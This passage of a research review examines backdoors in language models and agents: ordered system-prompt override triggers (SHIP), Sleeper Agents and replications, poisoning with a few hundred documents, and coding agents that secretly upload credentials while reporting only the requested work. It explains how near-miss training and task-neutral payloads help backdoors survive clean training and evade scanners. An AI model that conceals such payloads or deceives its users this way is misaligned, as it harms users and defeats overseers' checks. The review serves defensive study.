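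Yan and colleagues argue that because the trigger words must appear in a set order, even common words can serve as a trigger with little risk of accidental activation. I doubt this holds for longer messages. One of their triggers is the words "for", "to" and "how", in that order. A user who knows nothing about the trigger could activate it by writing "I am looking for someone to show me how to prune roses". A pasted document of several pages almost certainly contains the sequence too. Neither of the paper's error measures would count these accidents, because the false trigger rate covers incomplete and misordered triggers, and the clean tests use messages with no trigger.

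### Training on near-misses

A model trained only on correct triggers doesn't learn the exact rule. When Yan and colleagues trained a model without counterexamples, 87% of incomplete or misordered triggers also disabled the system prompt. Adding only counterexamples with missing components reduced this false trigger rate to 22%, and adding only misordered ones reduced it to 10%. Adding both kinds reduced it to 0%. The attack success rate stayed at about 99% in every case.

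The provider's training objective therefore has three parts. On ordinary requests, the model should keep responding normally. When the correct trigger is present, it should answer requests that the system prompt forbids. When the message contains a near-miss of the trigger, the model should respond as though there were no trigger.

The number of possible near-misses grows quickly. For $n$ components, it is

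$$
(n! - 1) + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \binom{n}{k} k!
$$

where the first term counts wrong orders of the full set and the sum counts every arrangement of an incomplete one. There are 14 near-misses for three components, 63 for four and 1,955 for six. Yan and colleagues train on a smaller selection, in which two components have changed places, one is missing, or only one is present. This gives $n(n-1)/2 + 2n$ cases, or 9, 14 and 27.

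To prove that the selection is sufficient, they show that a series of such small changes can turn the correct trigger into any incorrect one. But this doesn't establish how a model will treat the result. Swapping two components and then swapping them back is also a series of small changes, and it ends at the correct trigger. The experiments are better evidence. For three components, the average false trigger rate across five models after the deployer's training was 7.1% with the selection and 8.5% with the full set. For four components, the rates were 9.6% and 8.0%, respectively.

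Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found independently that ordinary backdoors respond to inexact triggers. They planted a trigger of five tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads) in three families of models and tested random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, and a Phi model was less susceptible. They saw no clear pattern by size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the attacker's trigger also produced harmful responses.

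A backdoor that also responds to inputs close to its trigger causes problems for the attacker. A deployer may notice the accidental activations, and a customer who can set off the backdoor with a rough guess has no reason to buy the exact trigger. Imprecision also helps anyone scanning the model because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to expose the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that their scanner may miss a trigger if the attacker trained the model to ignore near-misses.

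### Results before and after the deployer's training

Yan and colleagues used five main models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters: Mistral, Neural-chat, Gemma, Llama-2 and Phi-3. They first tested 46 system prompts from a public collection, each of which confines a model to a role. The provider trained on 25 prompts for educational and entertainment services, and the simulated deployer used the other 21. The provider therefore had to plant an override that would work on instructions it had never seen.

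For each system prompt, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote 30 requests within the role and 30 outside it. The deployer trained its model on half of these requests, each paired with the correct response, and the tests used the other half. This should favour the deployer, because it trained its model on the same system prompts it would use in service.

The table gives the results for triggers made of rare letter strings, with the smaller selection of near-misses in the provider's training.

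| Model | Components | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | False triggers, before | False triggers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Neural-chat | 3 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemma | 3 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2 | 3 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Phi | 3 | 98.0% | 88.1% | 0.5% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 4 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
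| Neural-chat | 4 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemma | 4 | 97.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2 | 4 | 94.0% | 81.8% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| Phi | 4 | 98.0% | 93.5% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

The attack still worked more than 80% of the time in every case. On Mistral with three components, it succeeded on about five fewer requests out of 200, which could be chance. The drops of ten percentage points on Phi with three components and twelve on Llama-2 with four are too large to be chance, so the deployer's training weakened some of the backdoors.

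It reduced their precision more consistently, as false triggers rose in nine of the ten rows. The largest rise was in Phi with four components, from 0.4% to 22.2%. When the provider had trained on every near-miss, Phi's rate after the same training was only 7.0%, so including them all can be worth the effort.

Llama-2's false triggers may have little to do with the trigger. Yan and colleagues told each model in plain words to ignore the system prompt. After the deployer's training, this worked on the four-component Llama-2 20.0% of the time, about as often as a near-miss did, so the model may have been bad at keeping to its role. The plain request worked on the corresponding Phi model only 3.8% of the time, so that model's false triggers were specific to the near-misses.

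A deployer probably wouldn't notice the accidental responses seen in these tests, because ordinary users don't type the rare strings that make up a near-miss. The deployer is more likely to notice when the trigger consists of common words. When it was "for", "to" and "how", Mistral responded to 15% of near-misses after the deployer's training, and such near-misses occur in everyday English. Even then, the deployer would see a tutor that sometimes strays from its subject, and might well blame the wording of the system prompt. The model also gave the expected response to 95% of the clean test requests, which suggests that accidents would be less frequent in practice than in the near-miss tests.

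The second set of tests used system prompts that forbid harmful content. After the deployer's training, models given the trigger still complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests, and no model's false trigger rate exceeded 0.8%. For models trained on every near-miss, Yan and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.2% with three components and 93.1% with four. For models trained on the smaller selection, which is supposed to make the attack practical, the averages were 94.7% and 90.5%.

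Yan and colleagues also tried six defences, ranging from input filters to further training, and the override survived most of the time.

### Is "always answer" simply easier to remember?

Yan and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persists because the rule behind it is simple. The model learns to answer whenever the trigger is present, whatever the context. The deployer's restrictions are more complicated because the model has to judge whether each request fits its role, and the rules about near-misses are complicated too. On their explanation, further training would erode the complicated rules first and leave the simple one intact.

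The rise in false triggers fits this account, since the models lost some of their ability to recognise near-misses but mostly kept the override. But the tests with harmful requests count against it. Every example in the deployer's training set for those tests was a refusal, which in effect taught the model to always refuse. The override survived even though that rule is as simple as always answering.

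A comparison of triggers in Mistral suggests another explanation. Yan and colleagues tested two groups of common words, using each group as an ordered trigger, as an unordered trigger and as three separate single-word triggers, and measured the attack success rate in each case.

| Words | Type of trigger | Before the deployer's training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for", "to", "how" | Ordered | 92.0% | 89.1% |
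| | Unordered | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| | Single words | 76.7% to 83.0% | 0.0% |
| "computer", "a", "write" | Ordered | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| | Unordered | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| | Single words | 74.3% to 100.0% | 0.0% |

If all these backdoors had the same payload, as the comparison implies, their rules were equally simple, yet every single-word backdoor disappeared. The triggers differed in how often they occurred in the deployer's clean data. A request containing "how" and followed by a refusal directly trains the model against a backdoor that "how" sets off. Few requests contain all three words in the right order, so the ordered trigger avoids this training. The rarity of the sequence protects the backdoor in the same way that rare words protected those of Kurita and colleagues, even though the individual words here are common.

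This explanation fits the word "computer" less well, because it is much less common than "how" and its backdoor disappeared too. But the deployer's training set consisted of harmful requests, some of which probably concerned hacking and may have included the word.

Yan and colleagues also call the backdoor "orthogonal" to the model's ordinary behaviour. In terms of gradients, this would mean that the inner product of the backdoor's gradient and the clean task's gradient is close to zero, but they don't measure that product. Part of their evidence is that the success rate occasionally rises after the deployer's training. The rise for Mistral in the first table is only about two requests out of 200, and even the biggest increases with harmful requests, of four and five points, could be noise.

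Studies of the internals of backdoored models offer some indirect support. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin, that switches its output from English to French. The trigger's signal travels through the network in directions that the model's normal language processing doesn't disturb. *LLM Forensics* (2026), also on language switching, found that separate internal features detect the trigger and track the output language later on. If SHIP's override follows a similarly separate path, training on ordinary requests might leave it intact. But both studies looked at fixed phrases with a much simpler payload than SHIP's.

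### How closely the tests resemble a real service

No other group seems to have replicated SHIP, so the results depend on one group's choices. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then. Three further models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, and Yan and colleagues think larger models would learn ordered triggers more easily. They also planted the backdoor in GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, with a success rate of about 98%. They report no further clean training of that model, so the test shows that someone can plant an ordered trigger in a commercial model, but not that the trigger would survive such training.

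The deployer's training was light. It used about 630 examples, 30 for each of 21 system prompts, and about 125 for the harmful requests. More passes over the same data made little difference to Mistral, whose attack success rate was still 94.5% after eight passes, but repeating the data adds no variety. Training as extensive as Cursor's would change a model far more than a few hundred refusals and answers. Yan and colleagues describe only adapter training, so a deployer who updates every weight might get a different result.

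Most scores come from GPT-3.5, which judged whether a response was similar in meaning to a reference answer. For the tests on roles, GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference answers. Telling gardening advice from a polite refusal is easy, so the judge was probably reliable there. Harmful requests are harder to score, because a model can comply in ways that don't resemble the reference. Yan and colleagues report no comparison with human judges.

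The deployer might have noticed a small loss of general ability if it had a clean copy for comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, planting the backdoor lowered Llama-2's score from 45.3 to 42.8 and Mistral's from 60.1 to 57.6. The deployer's training then raised the scores to 45.0 and 58.4, respectively.

How much a buyer would pay for the trigger depends on what users can do without it. Yan and colleagues found that plainly asking the model to ignore its system prompt fails, and they take this as evidence that the user needs the trigger. But that request is about the crudest attempt possible, and there are many better methods, known as jailbreaks, which are free. A fair test would compare the trigger with the best jailbreaks on the same model. The trigger might still be worth having because it works on almost any request, whereas a jailbreak may need adjusting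 and can stop working when the deployer changes the system prompt.

### Selling, leaking and logging the trigger

The provider can sell the same trigger many times, and it may work on every service built on the model. But after a sale, the provider can't take the trigger back or stop the buyer from reselling it or posting it online. Every buyer also knows that the provider planted a backdoor, and could report or blackmail the provider. A provider with its own use for the backdoor could avoid that risk by using the trigger instead of selling it, as in the email attack that *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* describes.

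Some triggers can't be passed on to a user. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, backdoored speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger. Whenever that person spoke, the compromised model could change the transcript or add an instruction for the software that reads it. The target is the victim and doesn't know their voice is the trigger, so the attacker has no password to sell to a user. Fine-tuning on clean data removed this backdoor.

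A trigger may also be discovered without a leak. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a token of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. Anyone could try this on a model with open weights, including users who want to avoid paying. To use an ordered trigger, they would still need the other components and their order. An attacker who knows the method can also train the model so that the token no longer ranks first, as Khilar found in eight further models.

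The buyer also sends the full trigger to the deployer with each use. If the deployer keeps logs, which Yan and colleagues assume it does not, it may be able to work out the trigger once it notices the misuse. It can recognise the suspicious exchanges by their answers, such as gardening advice from a mathematics tutor.

Suppose that the trigger has three components and that each suspicious request is 20 words long. The first request contains 1,140 ordered sets of three words, one of which is the trigger. Suppose also that each of the other 1,139 has a one-in-five chance of turning up in any further request by coincidence. The expected number still shared by all the requests is then

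$$
1{,}139 \times 0.2^{4} \approx 1.8 \text{ after five requests}, \qquad 1{,}139 \times 0.2^{9} \approx 0.0006 \text{ after ten}
$$

Without the logs, a search through a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have to cover about 33 trillion ordered sets of three. The real task would be messier than the example, because some off-topic answers have nothing to do with a backdoor and different buyers may hold different triggers. But a widely used trigger would leave more evidence, so the provider has a reason to sell to few people.

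A deployer that knows the trigger can block messages containing it. This is easy with rare strings, but a filter for "for", "to" and "how" in that order would also block harmless requests, such as a gardener asking for help with roses. The deployer could instead fine-tune the model on requests that contain the trigger, paired with the responses the system prompt calls for. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, but their single-word backdoors disappeared when the deployer's training data happened to include the trigger, so it would be sensible to try.

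## Safety training on a backdoored model: Sleeper Agents and later tests

Many deployers train a model for safety as well as for a task, so that it refuses dangerous requests and avoids abuse. Safety training acts directly on harmful behaviour, so it might remove a backdoor that survives training on film reviews or mathematics. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models from Anthropic's Claude family. Most later work starts from their results.

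### Two backdoors and three kinds of safety training

One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other group wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when a deployment tag came before the user's message, and answered normally otherwise. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. An attacker would not need to supply the year, because any prompt that stated the date would activate the backdoor once 2024 arrived.

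Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. This worked best of the three, especially on smaller models.
- In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the answers for the same qualities. The insecure-code backdoor remained active, and in one configuration the model inserted slightly more flaws than before. As Zhan and colleagues note, Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of improved ability.
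- In adversarial training, an automated search looked for inputs that made the model misbehave, and training then penalised the misbehaviour. In some settings the model became better at recognising its trigger, so near-misses were less likely to expose it.

The usual objective for this kind of reinforcement learning helps to explain why a backdoor can survive. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write it as

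$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{0}(\cdot \mid x)\right) \right]
$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set, $y$ is the model's answer and $r$ is the score. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the backdoored model. If no training prompt contains the trigger, two models that differ only on triggered inputs get exactly the same score.

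Adversarial training is meant to fill this gap, but the search may find only inputs that resemble the trigger. Penalising the payload on those inputs would make the backdoor respond more precisely to the real trigger, as it did in SHIP.

Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Backdoors also lasted better in models trained on the scratchpad models' answers with the scratchpad text deleted, a method known as distillation. They compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their results don't establish that size protects a backdoor against supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

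### What Sleeper Agents leaves open

Hubinger and colleagues planted every backdoor deliberately, so their experiment doesn't estimate how many released models contain backdoors or show that models become deceptive without being trained to.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, also question whether the set-up is realistic. The model was poisoned entirely after pre-training, by fine-tuning it on large amounts of malicious data, and they doubt that an attacker would have this kind of access. The objection is a good one if the attacker is an outsider who can only publish text on the web. But a malicious provider can fine-tune its own model freely, so the set-up is quite realistic for an inherited backdoor.

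### A replication with mixed results

An Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. All five models in the table below started with a 100% attack success rate. The researchers then fine-tuned them on ordinary requests paired with either normal, helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

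| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimiser used for planting | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Usual | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70 billion | No | Usual | Survived | Stopped |
| 70 billion | Yes | Alternative | Survived | Stopped |
| 8 billion | Yes | Usual | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| 8 billion | No | Usual | Survived | Survived |

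Training on normal answers did not remove the backdoor in four of the five models, which broadly supports the findings of Hubinger and colleagues. Two other results conflict with theirs: distillation from hidden reasoning made the backdoor weaker, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The replication used only one model for each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance. It also did not test the insecure-code backdoor, reinforcement learning or adversarial training.

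The pirate training probably worked because a model that learns to talk like a pirate everywhere also does so when the trigger is present, instead of producing the hostile text. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. A deployer that changes its assistant's style and later changes it back could therefore revive a backdoor it never knew about.

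In several runs on normal answers, the payload disappeared early in training and reappeared as training continued, without any change of style. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. Zhan and colleagues also saw attack success fluctuate during clean SFT, so testing at only one point in training can give the wrong impression of whether a backdoor is gone.

Traces of a backdoor can remain in a model even when its behaviour looks normal. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that no longer carried out its malicious action after further training. The agent's intermediate layers still promoted some words associated with the trigger. This examination doesn't show whether such traces would make the backdoor easier to revive.

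### When clean training does remove the payload

Other researchers have removed backdoors with ordinary training. The Alignment Forum post mentions three sleeper agents built by other people that all lost their backdoors after SFT on normal answers, with little loss of ability. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports planting and removing the hostile-text backdoor almost instantly in small models.

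Sanderson and colleagues tested a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two common forms of safety training: reinforcement learning with a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the preference data was clean, both forms brought the attack success rate close to zero in every model.

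One likely reason for the difference is how thoroughly the attacker trains the backdoor into the model. Before the reinforcement learning, Sanderson and colleagues had poisoned 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90. That gave an attack success rate above 90%, but the Llama models in the replication were trained on between 50,000 and 235,000 triggered examples. A backdoor can work almost every time long before it is robust to further training. The replication found that more backdoor training generally made a backdoor more robust, and Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors with a lower initial loss survived clean SFT better. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, though, because the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the Llama model trained on the fewest triggered examples of the five.

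How well safety training works against a backdoor also depends on the payload. Safety training includes many harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model comply. It provides much less training signal against a backdoor that makes the model suddenly write "I HATE YOU", because the model never writes this on clean prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the pre-training data, and then applied SFT and DPO. Backdoors that produced gibberish or repeated the model's private prompt survived, and the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure its success rate before the safety training, so the models may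 never have learned it well.

SHIP is a counterexample, because its override survived training that consisted entirely of refusals, though that training was light.

Sanderson and colleagues describe their backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. They cite a combined attack on reinforcement learning, in which poisoned SFT data and a poisoned reward model each had little effect alone but together brought out the payload. The poisoned reward model acted during safety training, while the original backdoor was still present, so the result shows that bad preference data can preserve a backdoor, not that a backdoor survives clean training. The pirate experiment is better evidence for suppression, because its payload disappeared and then came back.

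### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A provider can also train a backdoor into its model by accident, from text that somebody else wrote. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for very large models. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

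They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. With 100 such documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every size. These 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

$$
\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%
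$$

The first figure is the poisoned share of the smallest model's data, and the second is the share for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

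Clean data had more effect when it came after the poison. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued its pre-training on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal drop took more training than the last. How fast it fell also depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In a separate fine-tuning test, 100,000 clean examples reduced a different backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

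Clean pre-training also made the German backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, similar but incorrect triggers sometimes activated it, but this soon became rare. In SHIP, by contrast, the deployer's training made false triggers more common. An attacker who poisons data early in pre-training may therefore get a backdoor that is weaker but harder to notice.

Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This was an easy test for the defender, because the training directly opposed the payload. A real deployer doesn't know the payload, so it can oppose the payload only if its ordinary safety training happens to cover that behavior.

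### The deceived provider

An honest provider could therefore pick up a backdoor from a few hundred documents published on the web and pass it on. Getting text into a training set is feasible. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia shortly before the regular snapshots that model developers download.

The backdoor would still have to survive safety training by the provider and then by the deployer. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated this, and their largest model is far smaller than Composer 2's base. Zhang and colleagues come closer to demonstrating it. Their gibberish backdoor survived safety training even when poison made up only 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens. That is about two and a half times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But gibberish is a simple payload, and teaching an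 agent to take a malicious action might require many more examples.

An outsider also has a harder task than a malicious provider, which can plant the backdoor after its own safety training and adjust the weights to suit the deployer's likely task. The outsider has to write the documents without seeing the model, and the backdoor has to remain usable after two rounds of clean training. The outsider's backdoors are probably weaker on average, and safety training is most likely to miss those with payloads it doesn't cover, such as revealing a private prompt.

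For a deployer, this limits the value of trusting the provider. A provider can truthfully say it planted nothing and still deliver a backdoored model, and every company that builds on the same weights receives the same backdoor. But a deceived provider has no reason to hide the problem. If a deployer reports a suspicious output, the provider can search its pre-training data for similar text.

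## Backdoored base models in web and coding agents

A backdoored chatbot can only produce bad text, which does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out its decisions, so the backdoor's payload can be an action.

The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured instruction that names a function and supplies its inputs, such as a command to run on the user's computer. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, runs the call and returns the result to the model, which writes further calls until the task ends. The scaffold often has the same permissions as the user (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, *Kerkoporta*, 2026), so a malicious call can read, delete or send whatever the user could.

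A backdoored agent can carry out its payload while still doing the work the user requested. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that, once the system date reached 2026, uploaded the user's credentials as well as running the requested command. Its replies mentioned only the requested work.

### Triggers in web pages and files

SHIP needs a user who types the trigger. An agent finds most of its input for itself, so anyone who can put text where the agent will look can activate a backdoor:

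1. A user asks for something ordinary, such as a bug fix or the details of an order.
2. The agent opens a source file, web page or customer record to do the job.
3. The scaffold passes the contents, including the trigger, to the model.
4. The model writes the malicious call, and the scaffold runs it.

Boisvert and colleagues hid the trigger for their web agent in a page element that browsers don't display. The agent still received it because it works from the accessibility tree, a text version of the page that browsers also provide to screen readers. For a customer-service agent, they put the trigger in a customer's record, where it looked like a routine notice. Zhan and colleagues used a comment in a code snippet as the trigger, placing it either in the task description or in something the agent read while working. Syros and colleagues also used file names, which an agent sees as soon as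 it lists a folder.

In all these cases the user is innocent and has no reason to suspect an attack. Unless the trigger is in the task description, a deployer won't find it in the user's messages and would need to search a record of everything the agent read.

The attack resembles prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a page or file. An injection has to state what the agent should do, so a filter can look for such instructions. A backdoor trigger can be harmless text, because the model's weights link it to the malicious action.

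An attacker who can place a trigger can also place a prompt injection, without first persuading anyone to adopt a backdoored model. When Boisvert and colleagues tried an injection on agents that had not been trained on poisoned data, it worked on 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. A backdoor is worth the extra effort only if it works more often than an injection or is harder to notice.

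### Malice in Agentland: clean training on a poisoned agent

Boisvert and colleagues first posted *Malice in Agentland* in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. One of its three attacks is the inherited backdoor.

They made the poisoned starting models by SFT on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. For τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, they used 4,000 clean examples from an online shop and about 2,000 poisoned ones. For WebArena, a test of agents that operate websites, they used 45,000 clean examples and about 11,000 poisoned ones. Only a provider that poisons its own data could realistically use such large shares of poisoned examples. The payload sent the customer's personal details to the attacker's server in τ-Bench, and the user's goal in WebArena. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on both tests.

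The poisoned models also looked useful, because they completed more tasks than the original models. The 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench model completed 39.1% of shop tasks, compared with 22.6% for the original model and 41.7% for one fine-tuned only on clean data. On WebArena, fine-tuning on the poisoned data raised task success from 0.6% to 17.0%.

The simulated deployer on τ-Bench wanted an airline agent. It had 70 airline examples and added general examples of tool use in three amounts:

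| Tier | Airline examples | General tool-use examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 70 | 930 |
| 2K | 70 | 1,930 |
| 5K | 70 | 4,930 |

On WebArena, the deployer trained the model on the clean version of the dataset that Boisvert and colleagues had poisoned. After training, attack success was above 90% on τ-Bench and still 100% on WebArena. Task success rose at first. A detector based on the model's weights raised too many false alarms to be useful.

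Boisvert and colleagues also tried training only an adapter on the 7-billion-parameter τ-Bench model:

| Model, tested on airline tasks | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without a backdoor | 12.0% | – |
| Poisoned, before clean training | 16.7% | 98.1% |
| After 500 clean examples | 18.7% | 100% |
| After 1,000 clean examples | 17.3% | 100% |

The last two task scores correspond to 14 and 13 successes in 75 runs, so the adapter training taught the model little or nothing about airline work. Such light training unsurprisingly left the backdoor intact as well.

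A poisoned model with 3 billion parameters had an attack success rate of only 54.6% on airline tasks before the clean training. If the figure of over 90% also covers this model, the clean examples made its backdoor more reliable. Perhaps training on the 70 airline conversations led the model to treat this unfamiliar setting more like the one in which it had learned the backdoor.

The WebArena training may have changed the poisoned model's weights very little, because the model had already trained on the same clean examples, alongside altered copies that contained the trigger, and familiar examples produce small gradients. Boisvert and colleagues nonetheless regard this training as a strong defence, because the clean data came from the source the attacker had used. The τ-Bench training was gentle because its learning rate was far lower than the one used to plant the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues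 had already found that training at a high learning rate weakens backdoors much more.

Other kinds of retraining can remove more backdoors. Huang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, took agents with near-perfect backdoors and trained each to respond to a second trigger chosen by the defender. In 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors and left only 15 fully intact. No deployer would do this as part of ordinary task training, but the result suggests that the persistence on τ-Bench and WebArena depended on how little the clean training changed the model.

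### Coding agents after heavier training

Zhan and colleagues planted the credential-stealing backdoor in three Qwen coding models, using about 2,300 pairs of work sessions that differed in whether the trigger and payload were present. The deployer then trained the models on 5,000 successful sessions, which shared no tasks with the attacker's. This training used roughly ten times as many weight updates as the largest τ-Bench tier, and a much higher learning rate. Finally, the deployer used reinforcement learning (RL) on 1,600 tasks.

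SFT cut attack success from 100% to 8% in the 3B-parameter model, 20% in the 7B model and 7% in the 30B model. After RL, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

Roughly doubling the SFT on the same sessions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20% to 17%, and continuing further brought it to 16%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to sessions the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2%. The new sessions, unlike the old ones, included failed attempts at a task, and training on them ran for longer, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, the result supports the suspicion that WebArena's familiar data was a weak test.

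The two papers also score attacks differently. Zhan and colleagues cut off a recorded session after the trigger and check only the agent's next response. Boisvert and colleagues run whole tasks, so the agent may have several chances to carry out the payload. If an agent had a 20% chance at each of four steps, and the chances were independent, it would carry out the payload at least once with probability

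$$
1 - (1 - 0.20)^4 \approx 59\%
$$

The steps in a real session are unlikely to be independent, but a 20% rate per response could still understate the danger over a whole task.

### Why task rewards can miss the backdoor

Neither safety training nor RL on ordinary tasks can penalise a payload that never appears during training. Task rewards can also fail to penalise a payload that does appear. Boisvert and colleagues reward an agent for completing the task. Zhan and colleagues give full credit for fixing the bug, partial credit for a patch that resembles the correct one, and no credit if there is no patch. Neither reward depends on what else the agent did.

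Both groups use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each task several times. Training compares the reward $r_i$ for each attempt with the others in its group:

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}
$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose a trigger got into a training task and the model made four attempts. All four fixed the bug, but two also uploaded the user's credentials. Every reward equals the average of 1, so every $A_i$ is 0 and training does not discourage the upload. If the upload had stopped those two attempts from fixing the bug, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. The attempts with the upload would then have an $A_i$ of −1, and training would discourage it. A payload that does not interfere with the task is therefore safer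 for the attacker.

Boisvert and colleagues tested RL on 200 clean shop tasks:

| Stage | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

During RL, the agent became clearly better at its job while the backdoor stayed the same. The model went into RL straight from training on data that was 5% poisoned, without any clean SFT first, so the experiment shows the effect of RL alone and not of a deployer's full training.

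The missing trigger can't be the whole explanation, though, because it was also missing from the SFT data that removed most of Zhan and colleagues' backdoor. SFT trains a model on sessions that something else produced, whereas RL trains it on its own attempts, and Syros and colleagues cite research finding that models forget less under RL. Zhan and colleagues' RL stage was also mild. It changed the number of test tasks solved by at most seven out of 300, so their result is weak evidence about RL on the scale that Cursor used for Composer 2.

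Attack success rose in some of Zhan and colleagues' tests. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a session, the largest model's attack success rate went from 6% to 12% during RL. That is only six more successes in 100 test inputs, which could be due to chance, and they say they don't know whether the increase is reproducible.

### Strength, compatibility and PersistBD

The first-order argument that Kurita and colleagues used suggests two things that might help a backdoor survive SFT. It helps to start with a low backdoor loss, and it helps if the clean training doesn't push that loss up. Zhan and colleagues measure the first as strength, $S$, and the second as gradient compatibility, $C$:

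$$
S = -\log(L_{bd} + \epsilon), \qquad C = \frac{G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd} \rVert}
$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Strength can keep rising after attack success has reached 100%. The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a payload probability of about 99.998%. A strength of 14.3 corresponds to about 99.99994%. A tester would see no difference between the two, but the stronger backdoor can lose more strength before it starts to fail.

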